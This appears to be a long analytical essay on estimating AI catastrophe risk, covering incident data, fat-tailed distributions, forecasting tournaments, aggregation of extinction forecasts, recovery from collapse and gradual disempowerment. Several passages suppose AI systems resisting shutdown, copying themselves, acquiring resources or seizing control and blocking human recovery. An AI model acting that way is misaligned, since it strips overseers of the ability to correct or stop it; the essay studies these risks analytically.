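AI's own record should be the best evidence about AI's tail, but so far it is almost useless for this purpose.

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analyzed the 1,498 incidents in MIT's AI Incident Tracker as of June 2026. The tracker rates each incident from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and only ten have a rating of 5. The ratings only put incidents in order, and Giudici and colleagues warn against treating the steps between them as equal, so these counts don't establish that financial harm has a long tail.

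Nobody can compute an exponent from these ratings without knowing the actual size of the losses. About one incident in 150 has the top rating, 5, for direct financial harm. The exponent is about 1.1 if a 5 is 100 times as bad as a 1, and about 0.5 if it is 10,000 times as bad. The same ratings can therefore support the conclusion that rare, large losses make up most of the total, or the conclusion that they don't.

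In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff fitted several standard curves to fatal cases from the AI Incident Database. There were at most a few dozen such cases, and more reasonably fewer than ten. For deaths that AI caused directly, a log-normal curve put the yearly chance of 8 billion deaths at zero to the precision of the calculation, while a power law put it at about one in 43,000. None of the curves passed a statistical test of fit, and Freitas-Groff advises great skepticism about all of them. That skepticism seems right, because the choice of curve determines the estimate.

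Insurers have a financial reason to care about the same question. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, while the largest loss from a single incident seems to be growing. In 2022 a typical incident was an airline chatbot inventing a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google, claiming that false statements in Google's AI search results had lost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts, and families were suing AI companies for wrongful death. Trout and colleagues conclude that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if little is done about the worst risks.

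The lead author works for a company that insures AI, and a handful of lawsuits is too few to establish how harms are distributed. But the pattern is plausible, and it shows how a falling accident rate could mislead. If incidents become five times rarer per use but the worst ones become a hundred times larger, expected harm per use can rise even as most users find the technology safer.

Data on more incidents would improve estimates of the lower part of the curve but might never reveal the top. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) analyzes systems that change suddenly when an underlying quantity passes a threshold, as a beam bends a little under each added weight and then snaps. Records from below the threshold give little warning of what happens beyond it. The paper's argument is mathematical and doesn't establish that real AI systems have such a threshold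 for catastrophe. If they do, even a perfect record of today's accidents would be the wrong data for estimating the risk beyond it. For example, an AI that cannot resist shutdown may cause many smaller accidents, but it will never cause the kind of disaster that depends on resisting shutdown.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

If data can't show how likely the worst outcomes are, one response is to give those outcomes more weight. The economist Martin Weitzman made the best-known argument for this in 2009, writing about climate change.

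Nobody knows exactly how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause. Weitzman pointed out that people have to learn the spread of possible outcomes from limited data, and that this extra uncertainty fattens the tail, so the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly, as in a power law. He combined this with the standard economic assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are. If consumption falls to e^(−z) of its present level, an extra unit is worth e^(ηz) times as much as it is now, where η is a positive number that sets how quickly that worth rises. As z grows, e^(ηz) rises faster than any power law falls, so the expected value of one more guaranteed unit of future consumption is infinite.

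Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it means that people today should give up almost everything to insure against the worst case, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which concentrates on likely outcomes, can be badly wrong. Weitzman did not take the infinity literally. He suggested putting a finite value on the survival of civilization, much like the value of a statistical life, and showed that the answer then depends heavily on that value.

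William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that fat tails alone don't make the expected loss infinite, and that the result depends on the assumption about extreme poverty. If the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, society should pay any price to remove even the tiniest chance of ruin. Societies don't behave that way about asteroids, and few people think they should. If the worst possible loss is limited, the expected loss is finite, and an analyst can compare it with the cost of prevention.

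Nordhaus's objection holds completely if the only harm counted is deaths in a population of 8 billion, because no disaster can kill more people than that. A 0.38% chance of extinction amounts to 30 million expected deaths, no matter how fat the tail is. Weitzman's more modest point still applies, because the total depends heavily on where the limit is, and the limit is partly a moral choice. If extinction counted as ten times the loss of 8 billion lives, to account for the people who would otherwise have lived later, its share of the superforecasters' total would be 92% instead of 52%.

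## How far can forecasts of extinction be trusted?

The estimate that extinction accounts for about half of expected deaths from AI catastrophes depends on the superforecasters' 0.38% forecast, which nobody can check by waiting for the outcome. Evidence of its accuracy has to be indirect, such as how well the same people did on questions with known answers, or how much their forecasts change when the question is reworded.

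### The record so far

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate on them. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

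Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen. Applied to the year 2100, the no-change rule would give extinction a probability of zero, but its good record on short-run questions is no reason to believe that.

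Both groups badly underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
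| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Rapid progress in language models led to all four results, so the evidence is closer to a single surprise that the experts had considered two to four times as likely as the superforecasters had. If the results were independent, they would favor the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1.

In climate technology the experts did worse. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The experts had predicted faster change in both fields but were more accurate only in AI. That is a reason to trust them more on the speed of AI progress, but differing views about speed explain only a little of the disagreement about extinction. Most superforecasters thought extinction very unlikely even when the organizers told them to assume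 artificial general intelligence by 2070.

The institute also compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their views on risks by 2100, and every correlation was close to zero. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

Another indirect test is how well people predict each other's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares the best and worst fifths of participants by this measure. Among superforecasters, the best fifth put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the best predictors understood their opponents' arguments better, though very worried people can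 score badly even if they are right about the risk.

Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. These forecasters may have taken less care with distant forecasts because they didn't risk being embarrassed by the result, or they may have sincerely expected the danger to come late.

### Can a track record reveal inflated forecasts?

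In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that even a long record of accurate forecasts might not show that a forecaster's extinction estimates can be trusted. They imagine two forecasters, F and G. F knows the true probability of every event. G does too, but never gives a figure below 1%, so G would report a one-in-a-million risk as 1%, ten thousand times too high. They estimate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that F outscores G on the Brier score, and about a hundred million on the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

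The numbers are so large because F and G differ only on the 1% of events with a true probability below 1%, and even there the difference in score is tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that F and G answer different questions, so luck in the outcomes affects the scores much more than this difference does. If F and G answer the same questions, most of that luck cancels out. A rough calculation then gives about 100,000 questions, whichever score is used, which is still far more than any person will ever answer. Even a forecaster who passed such a test on elections and oil prices might be very bad at forecasting extinction.

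Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring rules push forecasts of rare events upward. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an uncertain forecaster has a reason to give a higher number. This objection is weaker, because the logarithmic score rewards forecasters for reporting the average of the probabilities they consider plausible, weighted by how likely they think each is. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2% should report about 1%, which is also the correct figure for calculating expected harm. The tournament also didn't score its forecasts for 2100 this way.

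### Percentages and odds

The tournament's organizers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median forecast for extinction by AI before 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up survey, they asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X" instead of as a percentage, and listed some probabilities for comparison, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The median answer was then 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. With 8 billion lives at stake, the first answer implies 160 million expected deaths and the second implies about 270.

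The follow-up asked for odds instead of percentages and also added a list of examples, so the odds format may not explain the whole difference. The examples, which included the 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States, could also have lowered the answers. Asking for percentages with the same list of examples would separate the two effects. The organizers didn't repeat the test on experts or superforecasters, whose answers would probably change less because they are more used to probabilities or had already settled on a view. But even an effect a thousand times smaller would change their forecasts by a factor of 600.

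Asking for forecasts as percentages may also inflate estimates of small risks. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, a psychology paper, cites a series of experiments in which people overestimated the probability of rare events and avoided answers close to 0% or 100%. One cause is that answers can't go below 0%. If the right answer is 0.01%, a forecaster can be too low by at most a hundredth of a percentage point, but can easily be several points too high. Pooling many answers doesn't necessarily remove this error, because most people err in the same direction.

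There is an opposite danger for very low estimates that come from an argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an estimate is only the probability of the event if the argument is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A forecaster might put the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million because people in remote places would survive. If the forecaster also sees a 5% chance that this argument is wrong, and a 2% chance of extinction in that case, the possibility of error adds 0.1% to the risk, which is a thousand times the original estimate and almost all of the total.

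The psychologists' results are about numbers people choose by feel, while Ord and colleagues write about numbers people derive. Tournament forecasts mix the two. They could be too high or too low, and there is no good way to tell which.

### Median or mean

Suppose three forecasters give extinction probabilities of 0.01%, 0.4% and 30%. The median is 0.4% and the mean is about 10%, so using the mean instead of the median gives about 25 times as many expected deaths.

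The mean is right if one of three forecasters understands the problem and you have no idea which. Each then has a one-in-three chance of being that forecaster, so the average of their forecasts is the overall probability of extinction. The median makes more sense if all the forecasters are estimating the same thing with some error and a few make wild mistakes. On the tournament's resolved questions, the median forecast was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation. That supports pooling forecasts, but it doesn't show that the median is better than the mean for extinction.

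A third method is the geometric mean, which multiplies the three probabilities and takes the cube root. Here it gives about 0.5%. It is less sensitive than the ordinary mean to the most worried forecaster but very sensitive to the least worried one. If the lowest forecast were one in 100 million instead of 0.01%, the geometric mean would fall to about 0.02%, while the ordinary mean would barely change. If any forecast were zero, the geometric mean would also be zero.

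In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates argues that "means are misleading" when estimates differ by orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6%, and he thinks the risk is more likely than not below 3%. One reader commented on the forum version that the case for the geometric mean was much less certain, and the person who replied agreed that there was also a reasonable argument for simple means.

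Bates may be right about how high the risk probably is, but expected harm also depends on the less likely possibilities. If there is a 60% chance that the risk is 1% and a 40% chance that it is 20%, the risk is probably below 3%, but the overall chance of catastrophe is 8.6%.

The mean is the better starting point for estimating expected harm, but only if the forecasters deserve equal trust. If the person who said 30% is a tenth as likely to be right as each of the others, the weighted mean is 1.6%, still four times the median. The estimate depends heavily on the weights, and the short-run record is little help in choosing them.

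Shendruk (2026) argues in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that forecasts shouldn't be pooled at all, because combining baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. That goes too far, since pooling can cancel individual errors even when each forecast is poor, though not an error that all the forecasters share.

### Who makes the forecasts?

If the people who forecast AI risk are unusual, they are likely to share errors. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that anyone who believes this can reasonably see a serious chance that the change will be for the worse. Forecasting also attracts people who already worry about existential risk. There is little evidence that could change their minds, so the forecasts may mostly reflect the opinions they arrived with.

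A later paper, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, supports the last point. People concerned about AI and skeptics looked together for questions whose answers would bring their views closer. One of the best short-term questions they found was expected to close only about one percentage point of a gap of roughly 20.

Selection could also make forecasts too low. People who build AI for a living have reasons to believe that it is safe, and those who fear it most may leave the field. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that underestimates are possible but don't consider them, because they think anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom has the burden of proof. That may be a sensible rule for legislators, but it doesn't help with estimating expected harm, where an underestimate is as bad as an overestimate.

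### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is about policy. They think a government that restricts people, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, owes them an explanation. They consider three ways to justify a probability.

A forecast can be based on past experience. Insurers can predict car accidents because there have been many similar ones. People have proposed comparing extinction by AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but we can't work out from any of these how likely humans are to lose control of a superintelligent AI. A forecast can also be based on theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture, but there is no comparable model of AI.

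Forecasts of extinction therefore rest on personal judgment, and the tournament's participants disagreed widely. A quarter of the AI experts gave extinction by AI at least a 12% chance, and another quarter gave it 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave it 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on such numbers, though they see a use for forecasts of AI's capabilities and economic effects.

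Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the evidence is much weaker than for asteroids. But a policy decision still depends on an assumption about the probability, even if nobody states one. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said that people at congressional hearings and policy workshops already assume the risks are large enough to matter, usually without giving a figure. A government that decides to do nothing is also assuming that the risk is low enough to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. A reader replied under their essay that if the forecasts are so unreliable, nobody can be confident of that claim either.

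Some decisions can be settled even when estimates of the probability of extinction vary widely. Suppose a measure would cut that probability by a tenth, and each death avoided is worth $10 million. The measure is worth about $800 billion if the probability is 0.01%, $30 trillion at the superforecasters' 0.38%, and $240 trillion at the AI experts' 3%. If it costs $50 billion, it is worth buying at all three. If it costs $100 trillion, it is worth buying only at the experts' figure, so the decision depends on whose estimate is right. Narayanan and Kapoor also favor policies that make sense across a range of estimates, but their test is stricter because the policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible.

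The weak part of this calculation is the assumption that the measure cuts the risk by a tenth. Another reader of the essay argued that a policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which a probability of doom doesn't provide. It is easy to say what the risk from asteroids would be if nobody did anything, but it is unclear what "doing nothing" would mean for AI, because companies already try to make their systems controllable to satisfy customers. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, retells a related story about a computer company that carefully forecast the demand for computing power but didn't ask whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops. An accurate probability of extinction could be just as unhelpful to someone choosing between safeguards.

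In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests replacing the single probability with separate figures for the evidence for and against an outcome. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side in six has a star, which Lohn calls the "belief" in a star. Up to four sides in six could have one, which is its "plausibility". The gap between them is ignorance. If you had to give one probability, you might say one in three, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

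An expert who gives extinction a 25% chance might have strong evidence that it probably won't happen, or almost no evidence, with a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%. A policymaker should want to know which it is. But Lohn's method doesn't produce an expected death toll. If we treat the second expert's figures as rough limits on the probability, expected deaths could be anything from 8 million to almost 8 billion. That range fairly reflects how little the expert knows, but it is nearly useless for setting a budget.

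### Forecasts by AI

In July 2026, AI systems reached the level of superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test that compares the two on questions about economic data, conflicts and other events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets.

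Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison because the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from superforecasters working largely alone. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute itself lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* also ranked the best AI systems slightly behind the top professionals that month and predicted they would catch up in about six months.

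Any remaining gap between AI and human forecasters hardly matters for extinction, because nobody can score an AI's forecast for 2100 any sooner than a person's.

AI forecasters could still help with the problem of small probabilities. They don't get tired, so researchers could give them the 100,000 questions needed to expose a forecaster like G. Researchers could also ask the same model for a percentage in one session and for odds in another, with no memory of its first answer. A model whose estimate of extinction risk changed a thousandfold between the two would deserve little trust on that question, even if it scored well on ForecastBench.

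### Order, direction and size

The forecasts are probably more reliable about which extinction risk is larger than about how much larger it is. Superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100. Experts on each risk gave much higher probabilities, but the AI experts' figure for AI was also about five times the nuclear experts' figure for nuclear weapons. If everyone exaggerates small risks by a similar factor, AI still ranks first. The ratio is less certain, because forecasters may exaggerate the risks closest to zero the most. For catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, even the order is in doubt, since superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons first while the experts' figures put AI first.

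Forecasters also tend to agree on whether a given development would raise or lower the risk, even when they disagree about almost everything else. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration gave AI extinction by 2100 a 0.1% chance. Karger said in an interview with Rodriguez that this would rise to 1% if independent evaluators concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. When the same person answers with and without a condition, much of their tendency to guess high or low cancels out. The size of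 the change is still a guess, and everyone could be wrong about its direction.

The probability of extinction is the least reliable figure, and the division of expected deaths is very sensitive to it. If the superforecasters' 0.38% is ten times too high and their forecast for catastrophe is right, extinction's share of expected deaths falls from 52% to 8%, again assuming that a survivable catastrophe kills 20% of humanity on average. Switching from percentages to odds produced a much larger error in the public survey.

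## How much irreversible harm could happen without extinction?

Forecasts of extinction leave out the other two irreversible outcomes, unrecovered collapse and permanent disempowerment. The total chance of an irreversible outcome is therefore a sum:

P(irreversible) = P(extinction) + P(survivable catastrophe) × r + P(disempowerment without mass death),

where r is the chance that humanity never recovers from a catastrophe it survives. A takeover that kills a billion people and leaves the rest permanently under AI control belongs with the survivable catastrophes, so it must not appear again under disempowerment.

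Superforecasters' medians in the 2022 tournament imply a 0.38% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and a 1.75% chance that it causes a catastrophe humanity survives. The AI experts' figures are 3% and 9%. The tournament had no questions about recovery or disempowerment, so the table uses three values of r and leaves out disempowerment for now.

| Chance of no recovery (r) | Superforecasters: unrecovered collapse | Total with extinction | Extinction's part | AI experts: unrecovered collapse | Total with extinction | Extinction's part |
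|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.40% | 96% | 0.09% | 3.09% | 97% |
| 5% | 0.09% | 0.47% | 81% | 0.45% | 3.45% | 87% |
| 20% | 0.35% | 0.73% | 52% | 1.8% | 4.8% | 63% |

If humanity fails to recover from only one in 100 of the AI disasters it survives, extinction accounts for nearly all of the risk of irreversible harm. If it fails to recover from one in five, the superforecasters' total for irreversible harm is almost twice their figure for extinction alone.

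### Would civilization recover?

Toby Ord, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez and the philosopher William MacAskill have argued that humanity would probably recover from even a very severe collapse. Survivors would have crops, livestock, books and scrap metal that the first farmers lacked, and Ord points out that peoples in several parts of the world developed civilization independently. MacAskill has reservations, partly because earlier generations have burned much of the coal that is easiest to mine, which could make a second industrial revolution harder than the first.

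Ord also put the chance that nuclear war destroys humanity's potential within a century at about one in 1,000. Superforecasters gave a nuclear catastrophe a 4% chance by 2100. If both are right, about one nuclear catastrophe in 40 would be irreversible, so r would be 2.5% at most. Combining two sources this way is rough, but it suggests that an r of 20% would be very pessimistic for nuclear war.

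Nick Beckstead argued in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015) that disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people could matter about as much for the long run as extinction, because they are usually far more likely and humanity might not recover from them. He thought recovery was much more likely than not, but even a modest chance of no recovery could be enough to make these disasters that important. Some people who cared most about the distant future wanted to concentrate on preventing extinction because they believed humanity would eventually recover from anything less.

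Beckstead's main reason for doubt is that nobody really understands why science, wealth and tolerance have advanced so fast over the past few centuries. The historians Beckstead consulted disagreed. Joel Mokyr thought the Industrial Revolution depended on an unusual scientific culture in Europe, without which no country would have developed computers or antibiotics. If he is right, a disaster that destroyed this culture could do permanent damage. David Christian thought something like industrialization was bound to happen once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge from one generation to the next, in which case the survivors' descendants would probably industrialize again.

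Past disasters don't settle the question. According to estimates in the GiveWell essay, the 1918 influenza and the two world wars each killed at most about 5% of humanity. The Black Death killed between 17% and 45%, but it came before the period of rapid progress, so it had little progress to interrupt. One reader commented that the plague had helped survivors in Western Europe, because labor became scarce, wages rose and serfdom declined. Beckstead replied that the modern world may work too differently for this to be very reassuring.

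A collapse could become permanent in several ways. During a long halt in science, a second disaster might wipe out a weakened humanity, perhaps with weapons built before the first one. Survivors might use up the remaining fossil fuels before finding a replacement. Or the first disaster might hit open societies hardest and leave an authoritarian state in charge, which could use advanced technology to stay in power indefinitely. Beckstead thought such a state would also be more likely to build a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals.

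A disaster might also do some good by warning people or giving them more time to prepare for dangerous technologies. Beckstead thought the harm would outweigh these benefits. People still cite the 1918 influenza as a reason to prepare for pandemics, for example, but it did much less to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons.

The superforecasters' figures fit Beckstead's argument well. For nuclear war, unrecovered collapse is as likely as extinction if humanity fails to recover from just 2% of the catastrophes it survives. This break-even figure is 1.3% for engineered pathogens and 22% for AI. On these forecasts, AI is the exception to the rule that smaller catastrophes matter about as much as extinction, as Beckstead had suggested it might be.

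If we again leave out disempowerment and assume r is the same for both causes, nuclear war becomes a greater irreversible risk than AI once r passes 14%.

The chance that a survivable catastrophe is permanent, r, is probably not the same for AI takeovers as for nuclear wars or pandemics. After a nuclear war or a pandemic, there may be nobody trying to stop the survivors from rebuilding. An AI that had taken control by force might have good reason to stop them. Suppose a quarter of survivable AI catastrophes were takeovers with an 80% chance of being permanent, and the rest were accidents or attacks with a 2% chance. The overall r would be 21.5%. An r of 20% is therefore reasonable for someone who expects AI takeovers, and 1% or 2% is reasonable for someone who mostly expects people to use AI to make weapons.

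### Losing control gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humanity could lose control of its future without a war, a coup or any sudden jump in what AI can do.

They begin by explaining why economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is that these systems need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. In the United States, about 60% of economic output pays for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

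AI could end companies' and governments' dependence on people. When a company replaces its staff with cheaper, faster AI systems, its competitors have to do the same or lose business. As wages shrink, people have less power as customers. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want, and a strike achieves little if machines do the work. Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist. If voters demand limits on automation, for example, the companies that profit from it can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and changing public opinion.

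Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live well on dividends or a government income, but AI systems make most decisions and control most resources. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so people struggle to afford necessities even in a booming economy. Even absolute disempowerment might not count as a catastrophe in the tournament, because the many deaths it could cause might come too slowly to meet the five-year limit.

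Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not be able to stop this process even if they noticed it, because the institutions they would use to resist would be under the same pressures. This explains well why resistance could be difficult, but it doesn't establish that resistance would fail. People would start with nearly all the votes, property and legal authority. A gradual process would also give them years to tax AI companies, spread ownership of those companies more widely, or reserve important decisions for humans.

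The argument that the process would be permanent is weaker than the argument that it could begin. Permanence depends on people losing their influence before enough of them decide to act, and nobody knows how quickly they would lose it. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial, which is too vague to convert into a number for the sum.

### One overwhelming event or many smaller harms

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk from AI. A decisive catastrophe is a single overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing power. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms weaken society over many years until a shock it could once have withstood causes irreversible collapse.

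In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) develops a similar idea in three claims: AI will cause many separate harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, surveillance and unemployment; these harms will make one another much worse; and together they will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

The important claim is that harms can make each other worse. Suppose an engineered epidemic would kill a million people by itself, and a cyberattack on hospitals would kill 10,000. If both happened at once, while AI-generated rumors persuaded people to refuse a vaccine, the total might be three million. Adding up separate estimates of the harms would give about a third of that.

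An objection to accumulative risk is that AI's benefits can interact, as its harms can. AI might strengthen defenses against hackers more than it helps the hackers, and a hospital system that had survived one attack might be better prepared for the next. Bales focuses on what could go wrong and assumes that AI's benefits won't prevent it, because the aim is only to show that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study. The harms so far also fall far short of collapse. One of Bales's examples of a costly attack, the WannaCry cyberattack on Britain's National Health Service, cost £92 million.

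Decisive risk faces a different objection, that it usually requires one AI to be far ahead of everyone else. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes a forecaster who was worried about AI but thought this was one of the skeptics' better arguments. If progress is smooth, a superintelligent AI might face many others that are nearly as capable, some of which would try to keep it out of military computers. That would make a sudden takeover harder, but it would offer less protection against a gradual loss of control, because people could keep losing influence even while the AI systems competed with each other.

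If accumulative risk is real, r depends on the condition of the society that a disaster hits. A society with working hospitals, trusted elections and reliable news might recover from a pandemic that would permanently ruin one where AI had already undermined all three. Forecasters who consider each disaster separately could then underestimate both how likely a collapse is and how long it would last.

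### An eight-week debate

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* is the full report on the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration of April and May 2023, which has done more than any other project to find out which bad outcomes different forecasters have in mind. The project had 22 participants in two groups of 11. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the 2022 tournament, all of whom had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1%. The "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. The organizers found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

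The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project over the eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on an online forum and met in pairs for video calls, where each person had to summarize the other's views. With the organizers, they came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions that would mostly have answers by 2030 and might change people's minds about 2100.

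Very few participants changed their minds. The skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4 came out. By the end, the most worried skeptic gave 2% and the least worried concerned participant gave 2.4%, so the two groups still didn't overlap. The organizers had chosen people who disagreed, so this gap doesn't measure how divided experts are in general.

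Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, so their main disagreement wasn't about whether powerful AI was coming. The skeptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents.

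The concerned group and the skeptics also disagreed about how much weight to give AI safety researchers' opinions. One proposed crux was whether at least three of five named researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030. The concerned group would find such a change very reassuring, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered wouldn't change their forecasts at all.

The project defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as either extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse meant that, for at least a million years, either the population stayed below a million or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, about 1% of today's level. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive in a booming economy would not count, even if it lasted forever. The 0.12% and 20% figures therefore leave out most forms of disempowerment.

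Rosenberg and colleagues also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The skeptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. Comparing these figures with the forecasts of existential catastrophe suggests that the skeptics expected roughly one in eight disasters of this size to be existential, while the concerned group expected nearly two in three. These ratios are rough, but they show how differently the groups judged the chances of recovery. Some skeptics described a future in which AI causes a major collapse, humanity recovers, and people then either control AI or choose not to build it.

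### Why the two groups agreed more about the next thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the organizers also asked about a wider set of severe outcomes, which included extinction, a fall in the human population to less than half its 2023 level, and very low human well-being. They defined well-being as very low if the median country scored below 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, based on how people rate their own lives. From 2020 to 2022, the median country was Bolivia, which scored about 5.7.

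These are the median forecasts for 2100. The extinction row adds the forecasts for three separate questions: extinction caused by people using AI, by AI intentionally, and by AI accidentally.

| Outcome of AI by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.06% | 15.5% |
| Population falls by more than half, without extinction | 1% | 5% |
| Very low well-being, mainly because people misuse AI | 4% | 2% |
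| Very low well-being, mainly because of AI's errors or side effects | 2.5% | 1% |
| At least one of these | 7.6% | 35% |

(In both rows on well-being, at least half of the population survives.)

Most of the skeptics' 7.6% comes from very low well-being, for instance under a global surveillance state. They thought very low well-being was about twice as likely as the concerned group did. Extinction was the largest part of the concerned group's estimate.

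The same question for later periods shows when each group expected trouble:

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

Subtracting the last row from 100% gives the published totals, in which the skeptics put the chance of a severe outcome at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%. Adding up the three periods instead gives 39.6% and 39%, which are almost the same. These are medians of separate questions, so the ten-point difference between the published totals means little.

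The organizers had both widened the set of outcomes and extended the time horizon. The concerned group's probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 167 times the skeptics', but its probability of the wider set of outcomes by that date was less than five times theirs. The gap in percentage points still grew, from 20 to 27, because the concerned group's probability also rose. Extending the horizon to a thousand years reduced both the ratio and the percentage-point gap, because the skeptics expected most of the danger to come after 2100, while the concerned group expected very little of it that late.

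The skeptics' 30% covers some outcomes that humanity could recover from, such as a halved population or a miserable century. It also leaves out futures in which people live well but have permanently lost control. The figure therefore can't serve as the probability of irreversible harm that is missing from the sum.

The organizers also asked about something closer to disempowerment, namely when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the future. The median date was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics, though three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". Some participants pointed out that such a displacement wouldn't necessarily be bad, since people might choose it or benefit from it. The answers therefore can't be used as estimates of the probability of a catastrophe, which also depends on how good or bad a future run by AI would be.

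### The split by irreversibility

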